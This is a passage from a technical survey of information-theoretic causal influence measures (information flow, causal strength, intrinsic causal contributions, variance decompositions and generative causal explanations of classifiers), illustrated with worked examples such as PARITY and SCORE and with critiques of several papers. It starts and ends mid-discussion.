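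Transfer entropy, which measures how well one time series predicts another, is a conditional mutual information and has the same weakness. Janzing and colleagues admit that Ay and Polani's example, in which two sequences copy each other perfectly, is a somewhat unfair test of it, because observation alone cannot reveal the copying. They therefore add a small error to each copy, so that one can tell from the data which sequence copies which.

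With an error probability of 0.1, the transfer entropy from one sequence to the other is 0.21 bits and the causal strength is 0.53 bits. If the error probability falls to 0.01, the influence becomes more reliable and the causal strength rises to 0.92 bits, but the transfer entropy drops to 0.06 bits. Schamberg and Coleman (2018) explain in *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* that the measures differ because a series can be easy to predict from its own past without being caused by it. Ay and Polani's information flow gives the same values as causal strength here, so the example doesn't count against it.

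### Cutting several arrows

When several arrows are cut, each loose end gets its own independent random input. Ay and Krakauer (2007) had earlier defined a similar cut that keeps the observed dependence between the loose ends. The two definitions agree for a single arrow but not for two. Suppose X in PARITY is a perfect copy of Z, and we cut both arrows into the output. Under Ay and Krakauer's definition, the inputs are pairs of values as they occur in the data, so the two values always agree and the output is still always 0. The two arrows together would then have a strength of 0 bits, although each arrow alone has a strength of 1 bit, which violates heredity. With independent inputs, their combined strength is 1 bit.

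In the wire-attack analogy, Ay and Krakauer's version requires the attackers to coordinate. It can also make variables dependent even when no arrows are left. Cutting both arrows in a chain of three variables would still leave the second and third dependent, because the values fed to them are dependent on each other.

Even with independent feeds, the strengths of individual arrows need not sum to their joint strength. In PARITY, each arrow into the output has a strength of 1 bit, and so do the two together. When inputs are redundant, the joint strength can instead exceed the sum. Suppose a model receives three perfect copies of a fair coin and returns the majority value. Cutting one arrow changes nothing, because the other two copies outvote the random value. The joint strength is 0.415 bits for two arrows and 1 bit for all three. An analyst who removed every feature with zero strength would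 therefore remove all three copies, leaving the model with no information about the coin.

A set of arrows can have less strength than one of its members. Janzing and colleagues credit an example of this to Bastian Steudel. In PARITY, when one input is a perfect copy of the other and the coin lands on one side 90% of the time, the arrow from X has a strength of 0.469 bits, but the two arrows into the output together have a strength of only 0.286 bits. The strengths of arrows with different targets, however, add up. If n receivers copy the same fair coin, the total strength is n bits, although the coin contains only 1 bit of information.

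### Estimating strength by shuffling a column

Randomly reordering the values of X in a data set gives an approximately independent copy of X with the right frequencies. For a model that returns class probabilities, one can estimate the strength of a feature's arrow to the output as follows:

1. Run the model on every row of the data and record its probabilities.
2. Shuffle the column of X, leave the other columns as they are, and run the model again.
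3. Repeat step 2 many times and average the probabilities for each row. This average estimates P_cut(y | z) for the row's values of the other features.
4. For each row, compute the relative entropy from the probabilities in step 1 to the average in step 3. The mean over all rows is the estimated strength.

The averaging has to come before the relative entropy, because a single shuffle of PARITY flips the output in about half the rows, and the relative entropy for those rows is infinite.

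Janzing and colleagues designed their procedure for mechanisms that nobody can run directly. They first fit an equation for Y and infer the noise in each row. They then shuffle X, recompute Y, and pair the new Y with the original X. Finally, they estimate the relative entropy between the real and the simulated data, using one half of the sample for the real data and the other half for the simulated data.

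They tried this on simulated linear systems with Gaussian noise. The estimates were noticeably biased for some arrows and became very inaccurate when a mechanism was almost deterministic, where the true strength tends to infinity. The procedure also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. This matters for arrows between features in the outside world, but not for arrows into a model's output, because the model computes its output only from its inputs. *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities* (Chaves, Luft and colleagues, 2014) shows that when some variables are hidden, the entropies of the measured ones can still give lower bounds on causal influence.

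Permutation feature importance, a common way to rank a trained model's features, also shuffles one column and runs the model again. But it measures how much the shuffling increases the model's prediction error, while causal strength measures how much the shuffling changes the output, whether or not the output was correct.

Permutation importance is more useful for deciding whether a feature helps the model predict, and causal strength for finding out what the model's decisions depend on. For example, if PARITY is used to predict the parity it computes, shuffling X reduces its accuracy from 100% to 50%. If it is used to predict an unrelated coin toss, its accuracy is 50% before and after shuffling, so X has a permutation importance of zero. The causal strength of X is 1 bit in both cases. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature needs causal strength, since a feature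 can influence decisions without making them more accurate.

Like the interventional Shapley value, both methods run the model on unusual combinations of inputs, so part of the measured strength may reflect how the model extrapolates.

### Influence through other features

The causal strength of the arrow from a feature to the output excludes the feature's effects through other features. In SCORE, it excludes the part of Z's effect that goes through X. If the model used only X, Z would have no arrow to the output and therefore no causal strength, although changing Z in the world would still change the output.

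Cutting more arrows does not solve this. Schamberg and colleagues explain why with Hesslow's example of a contraceptive pill. The pill may directly raise the risk of thrombosis, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises it. If the two effects cancel exactly, the pill's total effect is zero. But by heredity, a set of arrows has positive strength if any arrow in it does. Similarly, Z in PARITY has zero total effect, but the three arrows of the graph have a combined strength of 1.53 bits, of which 0.53 belong to Z → X.

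Holding X fixed blocks the path from Z through X and leaves Z's direct effect on the output, but no variable can be held fixed to block the direct arrow and leave the indirect effect. Pearl made this point in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) and proposed a definition of the indirect effect that does not require such a variable. His definition lets Z have one value for its direct effect on the output and another for its effect on X.

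Schamberg and colleagues express this idea in bits. When Z is set to z, the output has the distribution P(Y | do(z)). They compare it with three reference distributions, in each of which some of the influence of z is replaced by that of a value z′ drawn at random from P(Z):

- Total effect: both X and the output respond to z′. The reference is Σ P(z′) P(Y | do(z′)).
- Direct effect: X responds to z, but the output receives z′ directly. The reference is Σ P(z′) P(x | do(z)) P(Y | x, z′), summed over x and z′.
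- Indirect effect: X responds to z′, but the output receives z directly. The reference is Σ P(z′) P(x | do(z′)) P(Y | x, z), summed over x and z′.

Each effect is the relative entropy from P(Y | do(z)) to its reference. The average of the total effect over all z is Ay and Polani's total flow. For Z in the two running examples, the averages are:

| Influence of Z on the output | PARITY | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
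| Total effect | 0 | 1.66 |
| Direct effect | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Indirect effect | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Causal strength of Z → output | 1 | infinite |

In PARITY, these figures show the two influences that cancel in the total. In SCORE, all three effects are finite without added noise, because the part of X that does not come from Z acts as noise in the output. The direct and indirect effects still do not sum to the total effect. In SCORE they add up to 1.70 bits, slightly more than the total. Schamberg and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the fact that none of the effects can be negative. Calculating these effects also requires knowing the causal graph of the features and the mechanism of X, which calculating the strength of an arrow into the output does not.

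Another advantage is that the effects can be reported separately for each value of the cause. Causal strength is a single average, so, as Schamberg and Coleman point out, it cannot show which values or moments matter most. Suppose a model's output matches a fair coin X with 10% errors, except when a flag, on in 10% of cases, makes the output a separate fair coin toss. The causal strength of the arrow from the flag is only 0.06 bits, but when the flag is on, its effect is just over 0.5 bits, about as large as that of X when the flag is off.

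Schamberg and colleagues applied their measures to the effect of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, on winter temperatures in the Pacific Northwest. Their data were 9,840 two-week averages from nine runs of a climate model. They scaled each effect to between 0 and 1 and found that the total effect of an El Niño year was about three times the average over El Niño, La Niña and neutral years. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect through the previous two weeks' temperature.

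To check that the direct effect was not due to chance, they shuffled the years' phases only among cases with the same previous temperature, which breaks the direct link but preserves the indirect one. One fortnight's temperature also appeared to strongly affect the next fortnight's, but they warn that this link may not be causal, because atmospheric pressure waves could affect both.

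## Intrinsic causal contribution: what a feature adds beyond its own causes

Information flow and causal strength both give full credit to a feature that only relays its cause. Suppose a lender's model takes as input a customer's monthly salary, which a program computes by dividing annual salary by twelve. The monthly figure adds no information to the annual figure. But setting the monthly figure to another value changes the model's output, so the information flow from it is large. Cutting its arrow to the output is just as disruptive, so its causal strength is also large.

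In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing and co-authors propose measuring a variable's intrinsic causal contribution, which is only what it adds beyond its own causes. Monthly salary, which is calculated from annual salary, then gets zero and annual salary gets the credit, even if the model never reads the annual figure. In *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compare the idea to a relay race in which runner A passes the baton late, B passes it on late and C finishes late. B's intrinsic contribution is the delay B adds to A's.

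### Writing the output in terms of noise

The measure needs the mechanism of every variable as an equation,

Xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of Xⱼ, Nⱼ)

where the noise term Nⱼ stands for everything outside the graph that affects Xⱼ. The noise terms are independent of one another. Substituting the equations into each other, from the output backwards, turns the output into a function of the noise terms alone.

In PARITY, Z has no causes, so it equals its noise term N_Z. X is Z XOR N_X, where N_X is 1 with probability 0.1. Z cancels in the output X XOR Z, which leaves N_X. In SCORE, X = 0.8Z + N_X, so S = 1.8N_Z + N_X.

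The contribution of Xⱼ is the drop in uncertainty about the output Y when Nⱼ becomes known. If the noise terms of a set T of variables are already known, it is

ICC(Xⱼ | T) = ψ(Y | N_T) − ψ(Y | N_T, Nⱼ)

where ψ is a measure of the remaining uncertainty, such as entropy or variance. With entropy, X in PARITY contributes all 0.469 bits of the output's uncertainty and Z contributes nothing.

If a model's output has no randomness of its own, the features' contributions add up to the whole uncertainty of the output. A real-world outcome also has a noise term, which accounts for part of that uncertainty. A variable's noise term includes both chance and every influence that the graph leaves out. If the copying in PARITY ran through an intermediate variable that introduced half the errors, adding this variable to the graph would move part of X's contribution to it. The contributions therefore depend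 on how finely the graph divides the system.

### Interventions that leave the data unchanged

Noise terms have no causes in the graph, so observing one has the same effect on the probabilities as setting it. But an experimenter usually cannot access the noise term, which may just be a name for unmeasured influences. The 2020 paper therefore describes an equivalent experiment on the variable itself, called a structure-preserving intervention. The experimenter reads the values of the variable's parents, draws a new noise value from its usual distribution, and sets the variable to the value its equation gives for those inputs.

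For X in PARITY, this means reading Z, tossing a coin that lands on "error" 10% of the time, and setting X to the opposite of Z if it does and to Z otherwise. X still agrees with Z in 90% of cases, and the joint distribution of Z, X and the output is unchanged. X's contribution is the mutual information between the coin and the output, which is 0.469 bits. This method avoids the perturbation that worried Ay in the experiment behind information flow, where the experimenter sets X without looking at Z.

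### Order and the Shapley average

A contribution can depend on which noise terms are already known. If the output is the XOR of two independent fair coins, learning either coin first removes no uncertainty, and learning the other then removes 1 bit. The 2020 paper removes this dependence with the Shapley value, which averages over all orders and gives each coin half a bit. This requires computing the remaining uncertainty for every subset of the noise terms, so the work doubles with each added variable.

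An alternative is to average only over topological orders, in which every cause comes before its effects. One can then compute each contribution from ordinary conditional probabilities, because when the known set includes all the causes of its variables, knowing their noise terms leaves the same uncertainty about the output as knowing the variables themselves. With the equations above, both ways of averaging give the same contributions in PARITY, and also in SCORE if uncertainty is measured by variance.

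PyWhy's *Estimating intrinsic causal influences in real-world examples*, part of the documentation for the open-source library DoWhy, applies the method to real data, including data on the fuel economy of cars. In the assumed graph, the number of cylinders affects engine displacement, displacement affects weight and horsepower, and these two affect miles per gallon. The graph has five variables, so the program evaluated 32 sets of noise terms.

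The arrow from weight to fuel economy was much stronger than the one from horsepower. But the intrinsic contributions of weight, horsepower and displacement were all modest, because most of the variation in these variables comes from their own causes. The number of cylinders accounted for a large part of the variance in fuel economy. Fuel economy's own noise term accounted for about a quarter, and PyWhy attributes some of this to inaccuracies in the fitted equations.

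### Entropy or variance

Entropy works for any kind of output, including class labels with no natural order, and relabeling the output or changing its scale does not affect it. Variance depends on the scale, so a feature's share of the variance can differ between a predicted probability and its log-odds. Saha and colleagues nevertheless prefer variance because it is easier to understand and to estimate from limited data.

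SCORE gives a stronger reason to use variance for continuous outputs. The variance of 1.8N_Z + N_X is 3.24 + 0.36 = 3.6, so Z contributes 3.24 and X contributes 0.36, in either order. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* proves that the measure reduces to this kind of sum for linear systems.

With entropy, both contributions are infinite, for the same reason the direct flows are. Adding noise to the output makes them finite, but their shares then depend on the arbitrary choice of noise variance. With a noise variance of 0.01, the Shapley averages are 2.91 bits for Z and 1.34 bits for X, so X has 32% of the total. With a noise variance of 0.0001, X's share is 40%, and it approaches 50% as the noise variance approaches zero, whatever non-zero weights the model gives the two features. With variance instead of entropy, X's share is 10%, and adding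 noise does not change the ratio between the two features' contributions.

The Shapley average largely resolves Janzing and colleagues' XOR objection to explained variance, because it also includes what each input explains once the other is known. An average over only topological orders can omit this for a cause, because those orders never place a cause after its effect.

### Comparison with flow and causal strength

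| Feature | Total flow to output (bits) | Causal strength of its arrow to output (bits) | Intrinsic contribution, entropy (bits) | Intrinsic contribution, share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X in PARITY | 0 | 1 | 0.469 | 100% |
| Z in PARITY | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| X in SCORE | 0.5 | infinite | infinite | 10% |
| Z in SCORE | 1.66 | infinite | infinite | 90% |

In PARITY, the total flow from X is zero because setting X removes its dependence on Z. The intrinsic contribution keeps this dependence and varies only the copying error, which determines the output. Causal strength is 1 bit for both features because they play the same part in the model's rule.

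In SCORE, the model gives X and Z the same weight, but most of the variation in X comes from Z. The intrinsic contribution assigns that variation to Z, so Z's contribution is nine times that of X.

As the copying error in PARITY shrinks, the contribution of X goes to zero, and so does the conditional mutual information. For the intrinsic contribution, this is intended, because a perfect copy adds nothing of its own. But it makes the measure unsuitable for finding out which inputs a model uses. For example, a lender's model could use only a forbidden feature, and the measured contribution of that feature could still be almost zero if other recorded variables determined it.

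A feature's intrinsic contribution does not indicate the effect of intervening on it. PyWhy's second example uses water flow at five measuring stations on English rivers, three of which lie upstream of a confluence at New Jumbles Rock. New Jumbles Rock contributed little to the flow at the last station, Samlesbury, because it mostly passes on water from upstream. Diverting the river at New Jumbles Rock would still have a large effect at Samlesbury. PyWhy also expects the weather to affect all the stations, which would violate the method's assumption that their noise terms are independent.

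Saha and colleagues suggest that doctors could look for treatments with intrinsic benefits and extend them to more patients. This seems a mistake, because if doctors chose the treatment strictly by the severity of the illness, its intrinsic contribution would be zero however well it worked. The contribution also has no sign, so a harmful treatment could score as high as a helpful one.

### Same data, different equations

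The Shapley version needs more than the causal graph and the conditional probabilities, because different equations can produce the same probabilities. PARITY shows this with two ways of making X an imperfect copy of Z:

- Flipping: X is Z, except that with probability 0.1 an error reverses it.
- Sticking: with probability 0.8, X copies Z. With probability 0.1 it is stuck at 0, and with probability 0.1 it is stuck at 1.

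In both versions X differs from Z in 10% of cases, whatever the value of Z. Both produce the same data and the same results in any experiment that sets Z or X. They differ only in their counterfactuals, meaning what X would have been in the same case if Z had been different. If X was wrong because of a flipping error, it would still have been wrong with the other value of Z, whereas if X was wrong because it was stuck, it would have been right.

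Under flipping, the output is 1 exactly when there is an error, so X's noise term determines the output. Under sticking, the noise term specifies whether X is stuck and at which value. If X is stuck, which happens 20% of the time, the output still depends on Z and has 1 bit of uncertainty. An average of 0.2 bits of uncertainty therefore remains once the noise term is known.

| Order in which noise terms become known | Flipping: Z | Flipping: X | Sticking: Z | Sticking: X |
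|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z, then X | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| X, then Z | 0 | 0.469 | 0.2 | 0.269 |
| Shapley average | 0 | 0.469 | 0.1 | 0.369 |

SCORE has the same problem. If the noise in X is added when Z is positive and subtracted when Z is negative, the data do not change, but X's contribution to the variance falls from 0.36 to 0.18.

The 2020 paper acknowledges this with a more extreme pair of examples. In the first case, Y is the XOR of X and a noise term, both fair coins. In the second, Y is the noise term alone. X and Y are independent in both cases, but X contributes half a bit in the first and nothing in the second. The paper defends this difference by analogy with encryption. If X is a message and the noise term is a random key, the encrypted text Y looks unrelated to X, but anyone with the key can recover the message from it, so X must have influenced Y. The paper criticizes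 the topological version of the measure for avoiding such counterfactual information. That version gives X a contribution of zero in both cases.

The encryption argument is persuasive when the equations are known, as with a cipher. Nobody knows the equations for features such as salary or blood pressure, and no amount of data or experimentation on the features would determine them, so the user has to assume their form. A common choice is additive noise, where a variable equals a function of its parents plus a noise term. The noise can then be calculated as the residual of a regression. According to Saha and colleagues, the original work used this form for the car data. In another application, it used equations based on common sense, with every coefficient equal to 1.

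### Application to neural networks

Saha and colleagues wanted to replace such ad hoc choices with equations learned from data, and to apply the measure to the output of trained neural networks. They assume a known graph of the features without hidden common causes. They then fit a causal normalizing flow, a neural network that turns independent noise into realistic feature values through an invertible function that respects the graph. To estimate how much variance remains once the noise terms in T are known, they proceed as follows:

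1. Draw two independent sets of noise values. Make a third set that takes the terms in T from the second set and all other terms from the first.
2. Use the fitted flow to turn each set into feature values, and run the network they want to explain on them.
3. Compare the outputs for the second and third sets, which share only the terms in T. Half the mean squared difference between them is the remaining variance.

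They also prove that any two flows that match the data give the same contributions, but only within a restricted class of equations, in which each variable increases with its own noise term whatever the values of its parents. Sticking in PARITY belongs to this class, but flipping does not, because an error raises X when Z is 0 and lowers it when Z is 1. A perfectly fitted flow would therefore learn the sticking version and attribute 28% of the output's variance to Z, even if the true mechanism were flipping and the correct figure were zero. The topological version avoids this problem because it needs only conditional probabilities, and Saha and colleagues recommend it as an alternative suited to different contexts.

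Their experiments used three-layer networks on three data sets: a synthetic one, the car data, and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. They compared both versions with seven other ways to rank features, including permutation importance and rankings built from Shapley values for single predictions. No true ranking exists to check against, so they kept the top-ranked features, set the others to zero, and measured how much the network's output changed. They treated a smaller change as a sign of a better explanation.

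On the synthetic data, both versions and six of the seven other methods scored 1.9. On the car data, both versions scored 2.52, against 2.72 for the best competitor. On COMPAS, the topological version scored 5.18 and the Shapley version 5.17, while permutation importance came next with 5.48 and the worst method scored 18.29. The two versions beat the best alternatives by about 6 or 7% on the car and COMPAS data, but Saha and colleagues give no margin of error.

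This test is also probably unsuited to the measure. Suppose the lender's network receives both salary figures but uses only the monthly one. The intrinsic contribution ranks annual salary first. The test would then keep the annual figure and set the monthly one to zero, which would change the output drastically even though the ranking is correct by the measure's definition. Good scores show that the networks relied directly on the top-ranked features, and a measure of direct influence should also score well.

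A similar confusion affects the interpretation of the synthetic data results. Both versions assigned almost no credit to a feature W, and Saha and colleagues find this reasonable because W affects the true outcome only through two other features. But acting through other features does not lower an intrinsic contribution, as the annual salary example shows. The low value must come from the particular numbers in the simulation or from errors in the fit.

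On COMPAS, the topological version ranked recidivism as the most important feature and the Shapley version ranked it second, whereas most other methods favoured the number of prior offences. To investigate, Saha and colleagues trained classifiers on single features. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.897 for age, 0.896 for recidivism and 0.891 for prior offences. These small differences provide little support for any ranking. The scores also measure how well each feature predicts the outcome alone, not what it adds beyond its own causes.

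### Choosing the order instead of averaging

Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, avoid noise terms and work with the observed variables. They put the variables in an order and credit each one with the variance it explains beyond those before it:

Δⱼ = E[Var(Y | X₁, …, Xⱼ₋₁)] − E[Var(Y | X₁, …, Xⱼ)]

What the variables don't explain forms a separate residual. The components equal the intrinsic contributions for a given order if that order is topological, no variable is missing and the graph has no hidden common causes. Saarela and Karvanen mainly add a way to check separately whether each component is causal when some variables are hidden. In a topological order, a component is causal if the variables before it block every path through which a common cause could connect it to the outcome.

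In one example, the outcome is whether a patient receives timely treatment. A patient's social group affects their clinical condition, both affect which hospital they attend, and all three affect the outcome. A hidden variable also affects both the condition and the outcome. If the features are ordered group, condition, hospital, the group's component is causal because nothing confounds it. The condition's component is not causal, because the hidden variable creates part of the association between condition and outcome. The hospital's component is causal, because group and condition together block the confounding paths between hospital and outcome.

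If the decomposition of a model's output includes all the model's inputs, the last feature in a topological order always passes this check. The output has no other causes, so holding the earlier inputs fixed blocks every indirect connection. Earlier features can still fail if a hidden variable affects several inputs.

Saarela and Karvanen treat the order of the variables as part of the research question. Someone studying inequality may want to know how much treatment differs between social groups among patients with the same clinical condition. The condition then comes before the group in the order, even though the group affects the condition. The group's component describes the effect of changing the group while holding the condition fixed. In the hospital example, this component is causal only if the hidden variable is absent.

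In SCORE, the order Z, X gives 3.24 to Z and 0.36 to X. Putting X first gives 3.24 to X and 0.36 to Z. In this second order, Z's 0.36 is causal, since it is the variance that comes from changes in Z with X held fixed. X's 3.24 is not a causal effect of X, because it includes Z's influence on both X and the output. Averaging the two orders would give each feature 1.8, which mixes a causal quantity with a non-causal one. The Shapley average over noise terms avoids this because noise terms have no common causes.

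When the graph does not determine the order of several variables, Saarela and Karvanen prefer to group them, provided they play a similar role in the question. The XOR of two independent fair coins has variance 0.25. Averaging over the two orders assigns 0.125 to each coin, while grouping assigns 0.25 to the pair. Grouping leaves open how much each coin contributes, which is reasonable here because neither coin alone explains any of the variance.

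## Information flow from learned factors to a classifier's output

The measures described so far take the features as given. That works for a lender's model with columns for salary and bank balance, but the inputs of an image classifier are pixels, and the influence of a single pixel explains little. To explain such classifiers, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (NeurIPS 2020) train a second model, a generator, which produces images from a few numbers called latent factors. They use Ay and Polani's measure to calculate the information flow from these factors to the classifier's output, and they include this flow in the training objective so that the generator learns factors with as much influence as possible.

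### The graph

The generator has two groups of factors. The K factors in α are meant to influence the classifier, and the L factors in β account for everything else in the images:

α → image → Y and β → image → Y

The classifier returns a probability for each class, and Y is a label drawn with these probabilities. All factors are independent standard Gaussian variables.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose this graph on three principles. Its arrows should represent functional dependence and not just correlation, Y should be the classifier's output and not the true class, and there should be a path from the image to Y. Both α and β have a path to Y, so the difference between them comes from the training and not from the graph.

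Many explanation methods assume that features are independent when they may not be. For example, *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) treats a neural network as a two-level causal model and assumes that its input features are causally independent. The latent factors here are independent because the generator's user draws them separately, but images generated this way may not resemble the real ones.

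### Why the flow equals mutual information

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues wanted a measure that captures any kind of functional dependence and includes indirect influence. The average causal effect fails the first requirement because it detects only shifts in the mean. The second requirement favours information flow over causal strength, because causal strength is defined for single arrows and α has no arrow to Y. The arrow from α to the image has a causal strength, but that strength would include changes to the image that the classifier ignores.

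In their graph, the flow from α to Y is equal to ordinary mutual information. Setting α leaves the distribution of β as it was, so

P(y | do(α)) = Σ P(β) P(y | α, β)

while observing α gives

P(y | α) = Σ P(β | α) P(y | α, β)

where both sums run over β (for continuous factors, they are integrals). Since α and β are independent, P(β | α) = P(β) and the two distributions are the same. Substituting P(y | α) for P(y | do(α)) in the definition of the flow gives I(α;Y).

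The two quantities are equal here because the factors are independent. A slightly weaker condition would be enough, that α has no causes in the graph and shares none with β, as with Z in SCORE. If β caused α, the two quantities could differ, as they do for X in SCORE. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that mutual information is generally a measure of correlation and that its causal meaning here depends on their modelling decisions.

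### The training objective

The generator is trained to maximise

I(α;Y) + λ · D

where D measures how closely the generated images match the distribution of the real ones, and λ sets its weight. The classifier stays fixed. Training uses the gradients of the classifier's probabilities with respect to the image, so the method needs more than the ability to query the classifier.

For images, the generator is the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE pairs two neural networks, an encoder that turns an image into a distribution over factors and a decoder that turns factors back into an image. D is then the usual VAE training objective, a lower bound on the log-probability of the real images.

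Without D, the generator could produce anything that changes the classifier's output. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the loan if the number of late payments had been negative.

They choose K, L and λ as follows:

1. Start with β alone and add factors until D stops improving. This fixes the total number of factors.
2. Move one factor from β to α, then raise λ until D is close to its value from step 1.
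3. Repeat step 2 until the flow stops increasing, and keep the settings from just before that point.

Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, found this procedure vague and missing from the published code. To implement it, they had to decide what counts as "close" (within 5%, for instance) and when a quantity has stopped improving. Two users could therefore get different numbers of factors for the same classifier.

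The objective uses the flow from all of α together, because summing the flow from each factor would miss factors that matter only in combination, as in an XOR. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also consider the flow with β imposed, which in their graph equals I(α;Y) + I(α;β | Y). The extra term rewards factors whose effect depends on β, and this dependence would make the two groups harder to interpret separately.

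### What the objective finds for a linear classifier

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues can solve the problem exactly when the data are independent standard Gaussian variables and the classifier is P(Y = 1 | x) = Φ(a·x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The generator is also linear:

x = w·α + W·β + noise

The analysis uses one causal factor and enough other factors to fill the remaining dimensions, and it gives w and every column of W the same fixed length. For any λ above zero, the best w is parallel to a, and the columns of W are perpendicular to a. The causal factor therefore corresponds to the direction in which the classifier's output changes.

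Y has 1 bit of entropy by symmetry, whatever the directions, so the flow is largest when knowing α leaves the least uncertainty about Y. If w and a have length 1 and the noise is negligible, the flow is 0.28 bits when w is parallel to a, 0.13 bits when they are at an angle of 45 degrees, and zero when they are at a right angle.

Doubling the fixed length of w would raise the flow from 0.28 to 0.54 bits with the same classifier, because the generated data would spread twice as far in that direction as the real data. A large flow can therefore come from generated images that vary more than real ones. When nothing fixes the lengths, as in a neural network, only D limits this extra variation.

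A second example shows how much the learned factors can depend on λ. The classifier gives a high probability to Y = 1 only when two perpendicular conditions both hold, and the generator has only two factors, both causal. When λ is small, both factors point along the same diagonal, the direction in which the output changes most. Their directions diverge with a larger λ, because the data vary equally in all directions and two nearly parallel factors cannot reproduce that variation.

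### Digits and clothes

The first image experiment explained a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s in the MNIST data set with 99.6% accuracy. The selection procedure gave one causal factor, seven other factors and λ = 0.05. Varying the causal factor turned 3s into 8s and changed the classifier's label. Varying the other factors changed the thickness or slant of the digit but not the label.

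O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier. Closing a loop in a digit and rotating the digit affect the same pixels, so a map cannot show which change makes a highlighted pixel matter, but a series of generated images can. In this experiment, such images are also the only evidence that the other seven factors have little influence. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tracked the flow from the causal factors while choosing the settings, but did not report a separate flow for each factor.

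The second experiment used pictures of t-shirts, dresses and coats from Fashion-MNIST, with a classifier that was 95.2% accurate. It had two causal factors and four others, again with λ = 0.05. The flow was large from the causal factors and small from the others. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues then replaced one factor at a time with a random value and ran the classifier on the resulting images. Accuracy fell considerably when they replaced a causal factor and hardly at all when they replaced one of the others. They plot the flows and accuracies but don't give the exact values.

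O'Shaughnessy and colleagues report a joint flow of 1.03 nats, or 1.49 bits, from both causal factors. The maximum for three classes is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so at most 0.10 bits of uncertainty about the label remain once the causal factors are known. If the lowest achievable error rate is below one half, it is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. Someone who knew only the causal factors could therefore predict the label with an error rate below 5%, which O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe as explaining at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour.

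This guarantee covers only generated images, and it implies that few of them are ambiguous. The label is drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities, so an image classified as 60% likely to be a t-shirt and 40% likely to be a dress has 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The average can be as low as 0.10 bits only if the classifier is almost certain about most generated images. The flow term favours such images, so the generator may underrepresent borderline cases, which are often the ones that need explaining.

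Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper's description as a master's course project, because the published code did not run at first. They reproduced the main results on images. They also tried the method on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, but the generator failed to separate causal factors from the rest, which they attribute to the difficulty of tuning the model. VAEs for text are hard to train even without a flow term, and estimating the flow at every step requires many runs of the decoder and the classifier.

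Another practical drawback is that the generator is specific to one classifier. *LeapFactual* (2025) criticizes explanation methods based on conditional generative models for this reason, since they need compute-intensive retraining for each new classifier. An ordinary generative model can serve many classifiers, but its latent variables mix information about the class with other information.

### Binary concepts

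A continuous factor can be hard to put into words. Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, wanted explanations of the form "this letter is an E because it has a bottom stroke and a middle stroke but no right stroke". In their graph, each concept has a switch γᵢ, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and a continuous factor vᵢ for variations such as the length of the stroke. The generator receives the product γᵢvᵢ for each concept, along with global factors β such as slant:

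(γ, v, β) → image → Y

The objective maximises only the flow from the switches. Tran and colleagues argue that independent switches are a poor assumption, because strokes occur together in certain letters. They therefore run the encoder on the data and average its probabilities for each combination of switches:

P*(γ) = (1/n) Σ Πᵢ q(γᵢ | image)

Here q is the encoder's probability for one switch, and the sum runs over the n images. The flow term then weights the combinations by P* rather than by the VAE's own distribution, in which the switches are independent.

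The choice of weights can change the flow. Suppose the middle and bottom strokes each appear in half of all letters, and the classifier returns E exactly when both are present. The flow from the pair would be 0.81 bits if the strokes were independent and 1 bit if they always appeared together.

The flow from all switches together still equals mutual information, since the generator draws the group independently of v and β. This equality does not extend to a single switch, whose flow would depend on why it is correlated with the others. The graph contains no arrows or common causes that could explain the correlation. Tran and colleagues avoid this problem when evaluating single concepts by flipping one switch in an image, leaving the others unchanged, and recording how often the label changes.

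The tests used the letters A to F, the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and the three kinds of clothes that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had used. For the letters, the three concepts that emerged were a bottom, a middle and a right stroke. Over ten runs on the digits, the flow estimated from the VAE's own distribution was sometimes high even though flipping the switches rarely changed the label. The estimates based on P* agreed better with the effect of flipping. These results appear only as plots.

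For comparison, Tran and colleagues ran O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method on the letters with ten factors, three of them causal. Changing the most influential factor altered all the strokes at once, turning one D into a B and another D into a C. This makes the explanation harder to read, although the method's objective does not require a factor to affect only one stroke.

Tran and colleagues had to add terms to their objective. One term favours concepts that change few pixels, and another favours concepts that either add or remove ink but not both. Without these terms, the method found a concept that replaced a 4, 7 or 9 with a 1. This concept had a large influence on the output, but it did not explain why the classifier labels an image as a 1. A large flow therefore does not guarantee a useful explanation, and here the usefulness depended heavily on the user's preferences about what a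 concept should look like.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes a graph of nodes and edges as input, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds. This input graph is unrelated to the causal graph. *OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022) explains such a network's output by selecting a small part of the input, such as a ring of carbon atoms with a nitrogen group attached.

Their generator has causal and other factors, as before, but it generates only the edges. The classifier also receives the nodes' attributes, for example which element each atom is. Lin and colleagues treat the attributes as a common cause of the factors and the output:

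- factors → edges → Y
- attributes → factors
- attributes → Y

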